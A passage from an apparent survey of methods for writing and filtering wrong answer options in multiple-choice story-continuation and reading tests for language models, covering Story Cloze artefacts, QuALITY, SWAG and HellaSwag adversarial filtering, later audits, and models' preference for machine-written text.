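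The obvious remedy is to take some distractors from chapters before the start of the passage, since a solver will recognise any taken from the passage itself as text it has just read. This is easy with a passage of 8,000 tokens from the middle of a long novel. When the model sees the whole book up to the cut, there are no earlier chapters to use, so a test maker might take distractors from another novel by the same author, or from a sequel with the same characters, and accept that some details will give the answer away.

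### Choosing distractors by similarity

Random selection produces many easy distractors, even within one book. Alikhani, Bagherifard and colleagues developed a more selective method for *PerCoR* (2025), a test of everyday reasoning with about 106,000 items from Persian websites. Its sources include news, technology and health sites, so it is not a fiction test. Each item is a text cut off just after a conjunction, such as "because" or "on the other hand", with four possible continuations. All three distractors are the correct continuations of other items.

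The method relies on embeddings, lists of numbers that a program computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine of the angle between two lists measures how similar they are, with 1 as the maximum. For each item, the program scores every available continuation like this:

score = α · cos(passage, candidate) + β · cos(true continuation, candidate) + (1 − α − β) · cos(passage with true continuation, candidate)

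A large value for the weight α raises the rank of text on the same subject as the passage, and a large value for the weight β raises the rank of text that resembles the right answer. The program removes the right answer from the ranking and picks three distractors at random from the next 20 candidates.

To set the two weights, Alikhani and colleagues built a trial version of the test, had GPT-4o-mini answer it and recorded its accuracy. They did this 30 times, with random weights for the first ten trials and weights based on earlier results after that, and kept the pair that gave the lowest accuracy. The method resembles adversarial filtering, which replaces distractors that a classifier easily rejects, but this program only adjusts the two weights and writes no text.

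People scored 89% on the resulting test, based on the majority choice of three people for each item. OpenAI's o3 scored 92.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 91.2%, so both models outscored people when the test came out.

Alikhani and colleagues also used the method to make new distractors for HellaSwag, an English test based on video captions and how-to articles. For a harder version they drew from the ten highest-ranked candidates, and for an easier one they skipped the top three and drew from the next 20. Human accuracy was 90% on the original test, 89.5% on the easier version and 83% on the harder one. Each figure comes from one person who answered 200 questions, so small differences aren't meaningful. But the drop to 83% suggests that some of the closest matches were reasonable answers.

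Some of the published *PerCoR* items also support this. One text praises a phone and its Snapdragon 888 Plus chip, then breaks off after "Nevertheless". The official answer is about a cheaper version of the phone with another chip. Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose an option that starts with the concession that "this" is not the manufacturer's newest or best chip. Alikhani and colleagues count that option as incoherent, but it seems at least as natural after "Nevertheless" as the official answer. In other items, the distractors don't fit the text grammatically. For example, a text that stops at "Infants, while" can't continue with "your child is encouraged", whatever the topic.

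### Applying the method to novels

The most useful idea in *PerCoR* for a fiction test is to make every distractor the right answer to another item. Test takers then can't spot a wrong option from its wording alone, because the same words are correct elsewhere in the test. A test maker could collect the opening of every scene in a novel and use each one once as the true continuation and several times as a distractor. Cutting between scenes would also avoid the broken grammar caused by stopping mid-sentence.

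However, a single novel offers far fewer candidates than a collection of websites. The works of fan fiction that Sun and colleagues collected average 21.5 chapters, so the 20 most similar chapter openings would be nearly all of them. Scene or paragraph openings would give the program more to choose from. If the program also searched other novels, the test maker would have to deal with the names again, and the story of Becky and Laura shows that similarity scores may not solve that problem.

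Similarity can also be a clue to the answer. When β is large, the program picks three distractors that each resemble the true continuation but may resemble one another less. If so, a solver can look for the option that has most in common with the other three. Option B in the boat item has the same weakness on a small scale.

Searching for distractors that lower a model's accuracy needs particular care with fiction, because accuracy falls just as much when a distractor is a better continuation than the author's own as when it is tempting but wrong. In a novel, the text most similar to the next scene will often be the scene after that, with the same people in the same room. Alikhani and colleagues say that people may still need to remove ambiguous items. For a novel, this means paying someone who has read enough of the story to explain why each distractor can't come next.

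## Wrong options written by people

Someone who has to read each story to check the wrong options might as well write them. A human writer can design a wrong option for a particular misreading, as option C in the boat item tempts a reader who has lost track of the promise. The best-known test with human-written options is the Story Cloze Test. About a year after it came out, several teams found that a program could pick the right ending for most of the stories without being given the stories themselves.

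### Making the Story Cloze Test

Mostafazadeh and colleagues first collected 49,255 five-sentence stories from 932 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. The pay averaged 26 cents a story, and no sentence could exceed 70 characters. They then produced the endings in three steps:

1. They took 13,500 of the stories and removed the fifth sentence.
2. For each story, another worker read the remaining four sentences and wrote a "right ending" and a "wrong ending", for 10 cents the pair. Each ending had to include a character from the story and make sense when read alone.
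3. Three more workers rated each completed story as 1, 0 or −1 for coherence. The researchers kept an item only if all three gave a 1 to the story with the right ending and a 0 to the story with the wrong one.

The remaining 3,742 items, or 28%, formed a validation set and a test set of 1,871 each. In one item, Karen's new roommate invites her to a concert in a nearby city, Karen happily agrees, and the show is exhilarating. In the right ending they become good friends, and in the wrong one Karen hates her roommate.

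The true continuation in this test was written by a second person, who had read four sentences and was trying to finish them sensibly, rather than by the story's author. The human score of 100% also needs careful interpretation, because the researchers had already removed every item on which the three raters disagreed.

Mostafazadeh and colleagues tried nine simple methods, such as choosing the ending that shares the most words with the story or matches its mood. The best scored 58.5%, while always choosing the first ending scored 51.3%. They concluded that any model that did well on the test must have some deeper understanding of stories. But none of the nine methods had learned from labelled examples what a wrong ending looks like.

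### Choosing an ending without the story

Schwartz, Sap and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect of Different Writing Tasks on Linguistic Style*, trained a program to do exactly that. They used logistic regression, which gives each feature of a text a weight and combines the weights into a probability. The program used three kinds of feature:

- the number of words in the ending
- sequences of one to five words, with each noun, verb, adjective and adverb replaced by its part of speech, so that "Karen hated her roommate" becomes roughly "name, past-tense verb, her, noun"
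- sequences of four characters, such as "hate"

The large story collection contains no wrong endings, so the program was trained on the validation set. It then labelled endings from the test set one at a time as right or wrong, with 64.5% accuracy.

The actual test is easier because it offers two endings, exactly one of which is right. When the program gave both endings the same label, Schwartz and colleagues reversed the label with the lower confidence. This raised its accuracy to 72.4%, even though the program was given only the endings and none of the story sentences before them. The best published system at the time scored 74.7%.

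The features that Schwartz and colleagues call stylistic also reflect some of the endings' content. Replacing "hated" with "past-tense verb" hides its meaning, but the four-character sequences preserve some of it. Those sequences were the most useful features, and with them alone the program labelled 63.9% of single endings correctly. It may therefore have learned which subjects and feelings are common in wrong endings, as well as how people phrase them.

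They also built a language model that did use the story. It scored 55% when it chose the more probable ending, and 67.7% after a correction for how probable each ending was without the story. Adding its probabilities to the program's features set a record in early 2017, but using the story raised the score by less than three points, from 72.4% to 75.2%.

In another experiment, which matters more for tests made from novels, they compared the new endings with the fifth sentences that the stories' own authors had written. The authors' endings averaged 11 words, the new right endings 8.75 and the wrong ones 8.47. The program could tell an author's ending from a new right ending 68.5% of the time, and from a wrong ending 75.6%. People evidently write differently when they finish their own story than when they finish someone else's, even if they are trying to make sense in both cases. A test that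 mixes a novelist's sentence with distractors from paid workers combines this difference with the one between right and wrong endings, and the novelist is probably a more distinctive writer than the workers who made up these stories.

### Why a wrong ending reads differently

An *annotator artefact* is an answer cue that comes from the habits of the people who wrote the options. Personal style can't explain the artefacts in the Story Cloze Test, because the same worker wrote both endings of an item. The request for a wrong ending must have changed how they wrote.

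Right endings contain more adjectives and more uses of "and". Wrong endings more often start with a name and end with a noun. In *Tackling the Story Ending Biases in The Story Cloze Test*, Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018) found more negation in the wrong endings and more pronouns in the right ones. One sentiment program, which scores text from −1 to 1, gave the right endings an average of 0.146 and the wrong ones 0.011, but scores from a second program showed no significant difference. The word "pizza" was also a sign of a wrong ending. Sharma and colleagues suspect that workers replaced an object in the right ending with the first common thing that came to mind.

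Schwartz and colleagues note that people who are lying also tend to write shorter sentences with fewer pronouns and more negative words. They hypothesize that writing a wrong ending puts people in a different mental state. A simpler explanation is that a worker who earns 10 cents for two sentences needs a quick way to make an ending wrong, and the quickest is to deny what happened or reverse how someone feels. In one item Karen hates her roommate, and in another a woman who has been searching for a better job suddenly has "no reason to want to change jobs". Everyday stories mostly end well, so reversing them produces unhappy sentences. Wrong endings may use more names because they often start something new and have to say who it is about, while a right ending carries on from the fourth sentence, where "she" is enough.

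The human checks may have made the artefacts stronger. Three people were less likely to agree about an ending that was only slightly wrong, so obvious contradictions were more likely to pass the filter.

The differences most useful to a program are harder to describe than length or sentiment. Sharma and colleagues trained their own classifier on the endings, and it scored 71.5% with all its features, 69.7% with word sequences alone, and 50.3% with only length, sentiment and grammatical complexity. Right and wrong endings do differ in average length, but only by about a quarter of a word, which is almost no help in telling them apart in any particular pair. A test maker who checks only that right and wrong options have the same average length and sentiment will miss most of the problem.

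Clear instructions to writers may help. Schwartz and colleagues also tried their program on COPA, a test in which the solver picks the likelier cause or effect of a one-sentence event. COPA's writers were told to be as brief as possible and to avoid names and slang. The program scored 53.2%, close to chance, but COPA has only 1,000 items, so the program also had less to learn from.

### Other results without the story

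Other teams also found in 2017 that a classifier could often pick the right ending without the story. *Story Cloze Ending Selection Baselines and Data Examination* (Mihaylov and Frank, 2017) describes a classifier that represented each ending by the average of its word embeddings. It scored 72.4% with the story and 70.7% without it. Given only measures of similarity between the story and each ending, it scored 58.2%. *A Simple and Effective Approach to the Story Cloze Test* (Srinivasan, Arora and Riedl, 2018) reports that Cai, Tu and Gimpel's neural network reached 72.5% from the endings alone, and that a person who saw only the endings got 78% right.

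Srinivasan and colleagues then tested how much of the story was useful. Their network scored 72.6% with the endings alone, 71.6% with all four sentences of the story added, and 76.5% with only the fourth sentence added. They offer two possible explanations. Their sentence embeddings came from a model trained on novels, so they may already reflect how stories usually continue, and the earlier sentences could interfere with that. Alternatively, the workers may have looked mainly at the fourth sentence when they wrote their endings.

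A third possibility is that the full-story network was harder to train. It needed an extra component to combine the four sentences, and it had fewer than 1,900 labelled stories to learn from. Srinivasan and colleagues also trained it only once, whereas the other two figures are averages of five runs. Later results support this explanation, because stronger models do no worse when given the whole story, although they gain very little from the first three sentences.

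### The revised test

Sharma and colleagues tried two ways to get better wrong endings, using 5,000 new stories. In the first, workers again wrote both endings, but with stricter instructions. The two endings had to stay on the story's subject, differ by no more than two words in length and, where possible, have a similar tone. In the second, the story's original fifth sentence was the right ending, and another worker edited it until the story no longer made sense. Workers could not simply insert "not", and the edited sentence had to make sense by itself and stay within three words of the original's length.

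The stricter instructions made very little difference. Sharma and colleagues' ending-only classifier scored 70.9% on the endings from the first method, compared with 71.5% on the original test. It scored 69.5% on the edited endings, and the team chose that method. Raters then judged the items, this time by whether a story made sense throughout, made sense until the last sentence, or failed for some other reason. The revised test has two sets of 1,571 items each.

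Editing the original ending to make the wrong one has a clear advantage in a test with two options. Both endings keep most of the author's words, so their word counts became much more alike. A solver may notice that one ending is an edited copy of the other, but can't tell from this which is the original. If there are several edited copies, the solver can identify the original because it resembles them all.

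The classifier scored 64.4% on the finished test, down from 71.5%. The previous top-scoring system fell from 77.6% to 60.8%. Its designers had meant it to follow events, mood and topic, but like the classifier, it had evidently relied on artefacts.

How much better the revised test is remains somewhat unclear. Sharma, Allen and colleagues (2018), in *Tackling the Biases in the Story Cloze Test Endings*, a talk on the same project, give 55.8% for the same classifier, which would mean that the artefacts had nearly disappeared. The final release was still to come at that point, so the two figures may refer to different versions. In any case, a stronger program found more cues. Cui, Che and colleagues (2019), in *Discriminative Sentence Modeling for Story Ending Prediction*, trained a system based on BERT, a language model from Google, and then took away parts of the story:

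| What the system sees besides the endings | Original test | Revised test |
|---|---|---|
| All four sentences | 90.1% | 82.0% |
| All but the first | 90.0% | 81.9% |
| All but the second | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| All but the third | 89.6% | 82.2% |
| All but the fourth | 83.6% | 74.9% |
| All four in random order | 89.3% | 78.7% |
| Nothing | 80.6% | 69.1% |

Without the story, this system beat every 2017 system on the original test. Its score without the story fell 11.5 points on the revised test, to 69.1%, which is still far above chance. An ending-only score depends on the program that produces it, so a low score from a simple classifier doesn't prove that a test is free of artefacts.

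The table also shows that the items require little of the story. Removing any one of the first three sentences changed the score by half a point at most. In an example from Cui and colleagues, Janet trains hard for a wrestling meet, both wrestlers do their best, and the match "ended in a tie". The options are that Janet was content with the result and that she won the first-place trophy. The word "tie" is enough to rule out the trophy. Random order lowered the score on the revised test by 3.3 points, so the sequence of events matters only a little there.

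### How researchers use the test now

In 2026, Liu and colleagues ran the multilingual version of the Story Cloze Test, XStoryCloze, in four languages, with likelihood scoring:

| Model | English | Russian | Chinese | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) | 82.7% | 74.7% | 73.3% | 63.7% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 85.0% | 76.2% | 76.4% | 68.0% |

To find out which parts of a model deal with narrative, the study switched off internal features that respond strongly to stories. On the English items, this lowered Gemma's score by 9.1 points more than switching off the same number of random features did, and Llama's by 6.4 points more.

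Artefacts matter less in an experiment like this one. The models receive no labelled endings to train on, so they can't learn the workers' habits as Schwartz and colleagues' program did. The experiment also compares a model with a damaged copy of itself, so much of any fixed advantage from the artefacts should cancel out. The 85% is harder to interpret as a measure of story understanding, because a right ending may be a more ordinary sentence than a wrong one, and likelihood scoring gives ordinary sentences higher scores whether or not the model has followed the story. Translation doesn't remove the problem, because it preserves denials and unhappy endings.

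### QuALITY: paying for difficulty

Unlike Story Cloze, *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021) gave its writers a reason to make wrong options subtle. It consists of comprehension questions rather than continuation items, but its way of getting good distractors would work for both.

The texts in QuALITY average 5,159 tokens. Of the 381 texts, 285 are fiction from Project Gutenberg, mostly science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s, and three-quarters of the questions are about these. The other texts are magazine articles and other non-fiction. Pang and colleagues hired 22 writers, most of whom had a degree or professional experience in literature or teaching. Each writer read a whole text and wrote ten questions with four options each. One question is what a character called Russell fears most, and the options are being disappointed, losing his mind, being lost and alone, and living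 forever.

Two groups of readers then tried every question:

- Five people read the question and the options first. They then had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and another 5 seconds to answer.
- Three or five others read the whole text without a time limit. They also judged whether the question had a single best answer, and which wrong option was the most tempting.

A question counted as hard if most of the hurried readers got it wrong while the careful readers got it right. Writers received a bonus for each hard question, and feedback from both groups before the next round. They therefore had a reason to write wrong options that would fool someone who had only skimmed the story.

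Pang and colleagues dropped questions that the careful readers found ambiguous or couldn't agree on, leaving 6,737 of 7,620. They kept the easy questions but labelled them, and 3,360 of the remaining questions are hard. Fiction had the highest share of hard questions, at 55%, compared with 40% for articles from the magazine *Slate*. New readers scored 93.5% overall and 89.1% on the hard questions, while the best model of 2021 scored 55.4% overall.

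Even these writers left artefacts, since a model that saw the questions and options but not the text scored 43.3%, where chance was 25%. Pang and colleagues kept the overlap in writers between the training and test questions to a minimum, so the model had little chance to benefit from learning one person's habits. Some of its advantage may come from general knowledge about how stories go, since being lost and alone is a more common fear than living forever. The model scored 38.2% on the hard questions, so the time limit removed some of the cues but not most of them. The hard questions don't necessarily draw on the whole story either. The careful readers thought that only 26% of them needed a third of the text or more, compared with 22% of the easy ones.

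The method is expensive, at $9.10 per question, including the checks and the questions that Pang and colleagues threw away. For a continuation test, a test maker could give hurried readers 45 seconds with a chapter and careful readers unlimited time, then pay the distractor writers for items that only the careful readers get right.

### Rules from exam writing

Exam boards have dealt with the same problem for about a century. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, argue that people who build tests for language models should follow the rules that educators use, such as those that Haladyna and Downing published in 1989. Four standard rules are especially useful for distractors:

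- Make the options about equally long. In exams the correct answer is often the longest, because its writer adds qualifications to make it strictly true. In a fiction test the novelist has already fixed the length of the true continuation, so the distractors have to match it.
- Give the options the same grammatical form. If the true continuation begins with "She" and reports what somebody said, the distractors should too. This rule would have removed one of the clearest artefacts in the Story Cloze Test, the wrong endings that start with a name.
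- Avoid absolute words such as "always" and "never". Sweeping statements are usually false, so experienced test-takers reject them. Option D in the boat item, in which "everything would be all right", has this fault.
- Make each distractor tempting to someone who has misread the passage. It helps to decide on the misreading first and then write the sentence that would follow from it.

Option C follows all four rules but still causes trouble because it and B are so obviously a pair. One solution is to vary two facts at once. If the passage also mentioned an uncle who has no share in the boat, the four options could say that half the boat belongs to Marta's brother or to her uncle, and that he wants it kept or sold. Each of these details would appear in two options, so none of the four options would stand out. A solver would have to know both who owns that half and what Marta promised.

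Balepur and colleagues also recommend contrast sets, which are pairs of items with the same options but different correct answers. For the boat story, a second version of the passage could leave out the word "not", so that Marta's brother makes her promise to sell the boat. C would then be the right answer instead of B, and a solver who ignored the passage and gave the same answer both times would get at most one item right. However, the second passage would no longer be what the author wrote.

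Their most general advice is that all the options in an item should come from the same source. A continuation test made from a novel can't fully follow this advice when people write the distractors, since the novelist wrote only one of the options. Making the distractors by editing the novelist's sentence comes closest, because most of the words in every option are then hers.

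## Wrong options written by language models

Human writers are slow and expensive, and their habits end up in the test. A language model can write a thousand endings for a single passage, but the test maker must then choose the few worth keeping. *SWAG* (Zellers, Bisk and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to do this automatically, called adversarial filtering. Its text comes from video and film captions rather than stories, but the method can work on any text with a known continuation.

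### Adversarial filtering

A SWAG item consists of one caption, the first words of the next caption, and four ways to finish it. In one item, a woman on stage takes a seat at the piano, and in the right ending she "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". In one of the wrong endings she sits on a bench while her sister plays with a doll. The procedure for finding distractors has six steps:

1. Have a language model write 1,023 different endings for each passage, and take nine of them as the current distractors.
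2. Divide the passages at random into a training group (80%) and a test group (20%).
3. Train a classifier on the training group to tell true continuations from distractors.
4. Let the classifier score every option in the test group. A distractor is easy if it scores lower than the true continuation.
5. For each passage in the test group, replace two easy distractors with endings from the pool that score higher than they did.
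6. Go back to step 2 with a new random division, and stop when the classifier's accuracy levels off.

The classifier hasn't trained on the passages in the test group, so it can succeed only by learning patterns found across the whole collection, such as the typical length of a machine-written ending. Each round removes some of the distractors that show these patterns most clearly, so the next classifier has to rely on other cues.

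Suppose a classifier gives option B in the boat item a score of 0.6 and option D, with its reassuring sunset, 0.1. D is easy to rule out, so the program searches the pool for a replacement and finds "Marta counted the money again and put it in her apron", which scores 0.7. This distractor now scores higher than the true continuation, which is the aim of the procedure. But Marta might well do that, and as with *PerCoR*, the program can't distinguish a tempting wrong ending from a good one.

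For SWAG, the classifier combined four small models that relied mainly on style. The first used the text's length and predictability, the second averaged vectors representing the words' meanings, the third used short word sequences, and the fourth used the pattern of common words, with rarer words replaced by their parts of speech. Filtering reduced their combined accuracy from about 60% to close to chance. Filtering with the first model alone was not enough, because the other three could still detect cues.

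Paid workers then saw the true ending of each caption alongside five filtered ones. They rated 80% of the true endings and 33% of the machine-written ones as likely. Zellers and colleagues kept an item if the worker ranked the true ending first or second, and dropped any machine-written ending that the worker ranked first or called gibberish. The finished test has 113,000 items. People scored 88% on it, and the best models of the time scored below 60%.

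### BERT and HellaSwag

BERT soon reached 86%. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how by altering the items. BERT still scored 74.8% when it saw only the endings, and it lost less than 10 points when it saw the passage but the words within each ending were scrambled. It had evidently learned which words are typical of machine-written endings. The filter's four small models had been too weak to detect these patterns, so the filter had left them in.

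The researchers then repeated the filtering with BERT as the classifier. With endings from SWAG's original language model, BERT's accuracy never fell below about 75%, however many distractors the program swapped. With endings from OpenAI's first GPT model, it fell below 30%. Filtering only selects endings from the pool, so it can't remove a fault that all of them share.

HellaSwag therefore uses GPT to write the wrong endings and BERT to filter them. It has 70,000 items, 25,000 from video captions and 45,000 from the how-to website WikiHow. On the how-to articles, filtering brought BERT's accuracy down to about 35% with one-sentence endings, 40% with two sentences and 50% with three. Longer endings make machine writing easier for a classifier to detect, but they also make mistakes easier for people to spot. Before the items were checked by hand, people scored 93.5% on the how-to items, whose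 two-sentence endings averaged 41 tokens, and only 60% on the caption items, whose endings averaged 13.

Zellers and colleagues made the endings of the how-to items two sentences long. They called this length a "Goldilocks zone", where machine-written endings fool a classifier but look ridiculous to people. One wrong ending is an instruction for drivers to stop at a red light for no more than two seconds. Several rounds of human checks raised people's scores on the caption items to 94%. On the finished test, people scored 95.6%, while BERT scored 47.3% even after training on the test's own examples.

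The method relied on a language model that wrote fluent nonsense. In an item about excuses for unfinished homework, one wrong option is that you may be flying at high speed on a plane and need a traffic report. Today's models, when asked for the next sentence of Marta's story, usually write one that makes sense, so a test maker now has to ask for a sentence with something wrong in it.

Filtering items with one model also does little to make them hard for a stronger model. When Zellers and colleagues filtered how-to items with a smaller version of BERT, the larger version still scored 63%.

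### What the audits found

HellaSwag became one of the most widely used tests of everyday reasoning. In *What the HellaSwag?*, Chizhov, Nee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check all 10,042 items in HellaSwag's validation set, which most people use because the test set is private. Claude judged 1.5% of the right answers to be nonsense, but found at least one nonsensical distractor in 84.5% of the items. It found grammatical errors in 6.1% of the right answers, and in at least one distractor in 39.4% of the items. In 21.1% of the items, at least one distractor was as good as the right answer.

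Some nonsense was deliberate, since people were supposed to find the distractors absurd. But if an option would be absurd anywhere, not just after this passage, a solver can reject it without reading the passage. On average, the models that Chizhov and colleagues tested gave the same answer with and without the passage on 68% of the items. Many of the unchanged answers were wrong, so memorisation can't be the main explanation.

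In the audit, Claude found errors in 95.7% of the caption passages, but this finding is less serious than it looks. Chizhov and colleagues blame the old GPT model, which wrote only the distractors. People wrote the captions, and many stop mid-sentence, at words like "the man", because the options have to finish the sentence. Claude may have counted some of these unfinished sentences as errors.

Chizhov and colleagues then made a cleaner subset called GoldenSwag. They removed items with any of these faults:

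- a nonsensical or ungrammatical passage or right answer, or grammatical errors in a distractor
- a right answer that Claude disagreed with, several equally good answers, or no plausible answer
- options of very different lengths, with a stricter limit where the right answer was the longest
- a right answer that at least seven of ten models could find without the passage

The filters left 1,525 items, or 15% of the original set. Without the passage, the smaller models now scored below chance. This is only limited evidence that the remaining items require the passage, because the researchers had used the same models to decide which items to remove.

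*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) used language models to check both versions against 19 rules from exam writing. Every sampled HellaSwag item broke at least two rules. The share of items with more than one right answer fell from 18% in HellaSwag to 4% in GoldenSwag, but the share with a grammatical mismatch between the passage and the options rose from 68% to 79%. GoldenSwag contains no new text, so the filtering must have kept a larger share of the items with mismatches than of those without.

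Another repair is to add distractors written by language models, as MMLU-Pro did. Its predecessor, MMLU, is a large set of exam questions in many subjects. The ten models in the BenchMarker study averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. Some of that drop is legitimate, since more options make guessing harder. But the share of questions with implausible distractors also rose from 7% to 17%, and the share with a "wrong" option that was actually correct rose from 10% to 22%. For example, one question asks how an element's atomic number changes when it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", and a language model added the distractor "does not change", which means the same thing.

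These percentages are estimates, because the checkers make mistakes too. The best single model matched human judgements about rule-breaking 82% of the time, but a program that never reported a fault would have matched them 74% of the time.

Language models do not yet edit such items reliably either. Balepur and colleagues gave three models questions from another test, with a list of each question's faults, and asked for corrected versions. The share of questions with two or more faults fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but more than half of the rewritten questions had a new fault.

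### Summaries of scenes: NarrativeXL

In *NarrativeXL*, Moskvichev and Mai (2023) had a language model write the right options and many of the wrong ones. They went through Project Gutenberg books by hand, kept 1,500 that told a single connected story, and removed prefaces, contents pages and notes. A program cut each book into pieces of about 500 words, and GPT-3.5 summarised every piece, producing about 150 summaries per book.

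The questions interrupt the book at some point and ask which of several scenes the reader has already come across. The last of the six options is "None of the above". There are 726,803 questions, with three kinds of distractor:

- summaries of scenes from later in the same book
- summaries of scenes from other books, with the characters' names replaced by names from this one
- distorted summaries, in which GPT-3.5 kept the setting and the people but changed the events

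These recognition questions are about what has already happened, so they don't test whether a model can tell what comes next. The design would be easy to adapt by asking which summary describes the next scene. One advantage is that no option contains the novelist's sentences, so a model can't find the right answer by telling the novelist's style from a machine's.

In the first two kinds of question, GPT-3.5 wrote all the summaries in the same way, so Moskvichev and Mai argue that their style can't give away the answer. But with the distorted summaries, BERT picked the right option 52.4% of the time from the options alone, where chance was 16.7%, so GPT-3.5 evidently wrote those summaries differently.

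A published example suggests how a solver who hasn't read the book could still pick the true summary, by guessing that the stranger closing idea came from a real novel. In the book, Adela enjoys a yachting trip while Arabella is miserable at home. The true summary ends with the novel's observation that people who have suffered a great fall rarely indulge in melancholy until they can treat it as a luxury. In the distorted version, the two women take a walk in the countryside, someone learns "a valuable lesson about the importance of solitude", and the closing idea is the platitude that adversity reveals a person's true strength.

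Even when one model writes all the options, the wording can therefore still give away the right answer if the model invents some options and summarises the others. *Recipe-Matching, Not Equivalence* (2026) describes a similar problem in a test where a search program must find rewritten versions of a problem among near misses. A simple classifier based on short word sequences could partly separate the right answers from the near misses without looking at the original problem. Given a random right answer and a random near miss, it would score the right answer higher 75% of the time.

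### Chronologic's questions

*Chronologic* begins each question with a description of the source, such as a religious magazine published in New York in 1903, and takes the correct answer from that source. The distractors may come from a language model, another text of the time, elsewhere in the same book, or the researchers themselves. Some reverse the correct answer. For example, a 1910 book on Argentina says that French trade will flourish wherever there are women and luxury, and in the reversed version it withers wherever there is scarcity and simplicity.

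Underwood and colleagues also reuse some distractors as correct answers, as in *PerCoR*. The correct answer to a question about the soul after death depends on the religious writer, so a passage that is wrong for the 1903 magazine may be right in another item.

Of the 866 questions, the 115 that ask for a line of dialogue use fiction most clearly. The solver gets a description of a character and a summary of the situation, but no passage from the story. One question comes from *Kin-da-shon's wife*, an 1892 novel by the American writer Carrie M. W. Willard. The character is Yealh-neddy, an arrogant man with "evil eyes". As a boat departs, he loudly declares that he has cut the thongs from a girl called Sha-hehe and asks for her to be healed. The solver has to choose what he might say.

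In the novel, he announces that he has cut the thongs and continues, "Cover her and heal her, old woman, against the time I come again." He then adds that he will want her then. There are five distractors:

- a remark about having no more eagles than "we've talons for"
- an order to someone called Usha to get into the boat and take the paddle
- "Leave me be, or suffer my wrath."
- a statement that he has "severed" the thongs and now demands healing, "lest the sea claim her"
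- a speech that starts with "Ho!", repeats that he has cut the thongs, and asks for her to be "made whole" before the boat is out of sight

The first three don't mention the thongs or the healing, so anyone who has read the question can reject them. That leaves three options, so a guess will be right a third of the time. The order to Usha was probably taken from the same book. It has the right style and also mentions a boat, but it fits a different moment.

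The last two match the situation, so the solver has to judge how a man like this would speak in a novel of 1892. But both closely paraphrase the summary in old-fashioned language. The real speech is the longest of the six and contains two things the summary leaves out, the old woman and the threat to come back for the girl. A solver who looks for the option that adds something new will choose correctly without knowing anything about the period.

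Underwood and colleagues describe the same pattern in answers written by recent models, which tend to exaggerate the differences between old and modern prose. The models put "thee" and "thou" where nobody would have said them, and they can make female characters too pious.

### Which kinds of distractor beat the models

Underwood and colleagues counted how often each kind of distractor beat a model on 346 questions that need fine judgement. Under likelihood scoring, a distractor beats the model if the model gives it a higher probability than the correct answer. In free generation, the model writes its own answer, and the distractor beats it if another language model, acting as judge, rates the distractor above that answer.

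| Kind of distractor | Wins under likelihood scoring | Wins in free generation |
|---|---|---|
| Partly valid | 64% | 69% |
| By a language model | 55% | 35% |
| Handwritten by the researchers | 39% | 24% |
| From another real source | 37% | 20% |
| From the same book | 28% | 24% |
| From the same character | 23% | 33% |
| Reversal of the correct answer | 17% | 44% |

A researcher had marked some distractors in advance as partly valid, and most of these came from language models. Their high selection rate shows that people can predict which distractors will be difficult, but also that the hardest distractors are often partly right.

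The likelihood column is more relevant to a multiple-choice test than the free-generation column. In free generation, a distractor wins by being better than the model's own attempt, so a high rate may only mean that the attempt was poor. In the likelihood column, distractors written by language models won 55% of the time, about twice as often as text from the same book, and reversed answers won only 17% of the time.

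Style probably explains much of this order. A reversed answer keeps most of the author's words, so both options are about equally old-fashioned, and the comparison depends on the few words that changed. A language model's distractor may be chosen just because its prose is more modern. The 55% therefore mixes the effects of style and content, and a test maker can't tell from it how many of these distractors were tempting because of their content.

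### A taste for machine prose

If a model assigns higher probability to machine-written prose, it may be at a particular disadvantage on questions whose distractors it wrote itself. Underwood and colleagues warn that gpt-oss 20B and Mistral Small 24B, which wrote many of the distractors in *Chronologic*, might be especially likely to choose them under likelihood scoring.

Recent experiments suggest that models do prefer machine-written distractors, largely regardless of whether the distractors come from their own model family. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026), a study of social reasoning about young children, has questions with one distractor from a human expert and two from a Qwen model. Seventeen models gave 7,645 wrong answers. Random choice among the distractors would have put a third of these on the human one, but it drew only 22.1%. The figure was 21.0% for Qwen models and 22.9%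 for the others. The experiment can't show whether the machine-written distractors drew more errors because of their style or because they contained more convincing wrong ideas.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), whose author runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, reanalyses an earlier experiment in which models chose between product descriptions written by people and by GPT-4. The five models chose GPT-4's descriptions between 77% and 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time. Models' extra preference for their own text averaged 1.9 percentage points, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

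In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), a language model rated stories by people and by machines without being told which were which. It favoured the machine-written stories, but human readers didn't. Rating a story is a different task from choosing its next sentence, but a model that favours machine-written stories may well choose a polished distractor over a novelist's awkward sentence.

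*Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* (2026) compares distractors from several language models and finds that they resemble one another but not the ones that people wrote. The overlap was greatest between models from the same family. Using several models to write the distractors may therefore do little to reduce the problem.

The bias can also work in a model's favour. *Silencer* (2025) found that models generally do better on tests they generated themselves. But the models generated whole tests, so their advantage may come from the questions and right answers rather than the distractors.

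A test with biased scores can still be useful for ranking models. *D-GEN* (2025) introduces a language model trained to write distractors, and replacing the original distractors with the model's left the ranking of 42 model configurations consistent. If a shared bias lowers all the models' scores by a similar amount, their order can stay the same. The D-GEN questions weren't about fiction, however, and a consistent ranking doesn't show that the test measures what it is supposed to.

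### Recognising machine prose and rejecting it

A strong model can also recognise machine prose and use it as an answer cue. Given the information that one option comes from a novel and the rest from a language model, it only has to pick the one that a person wrote.

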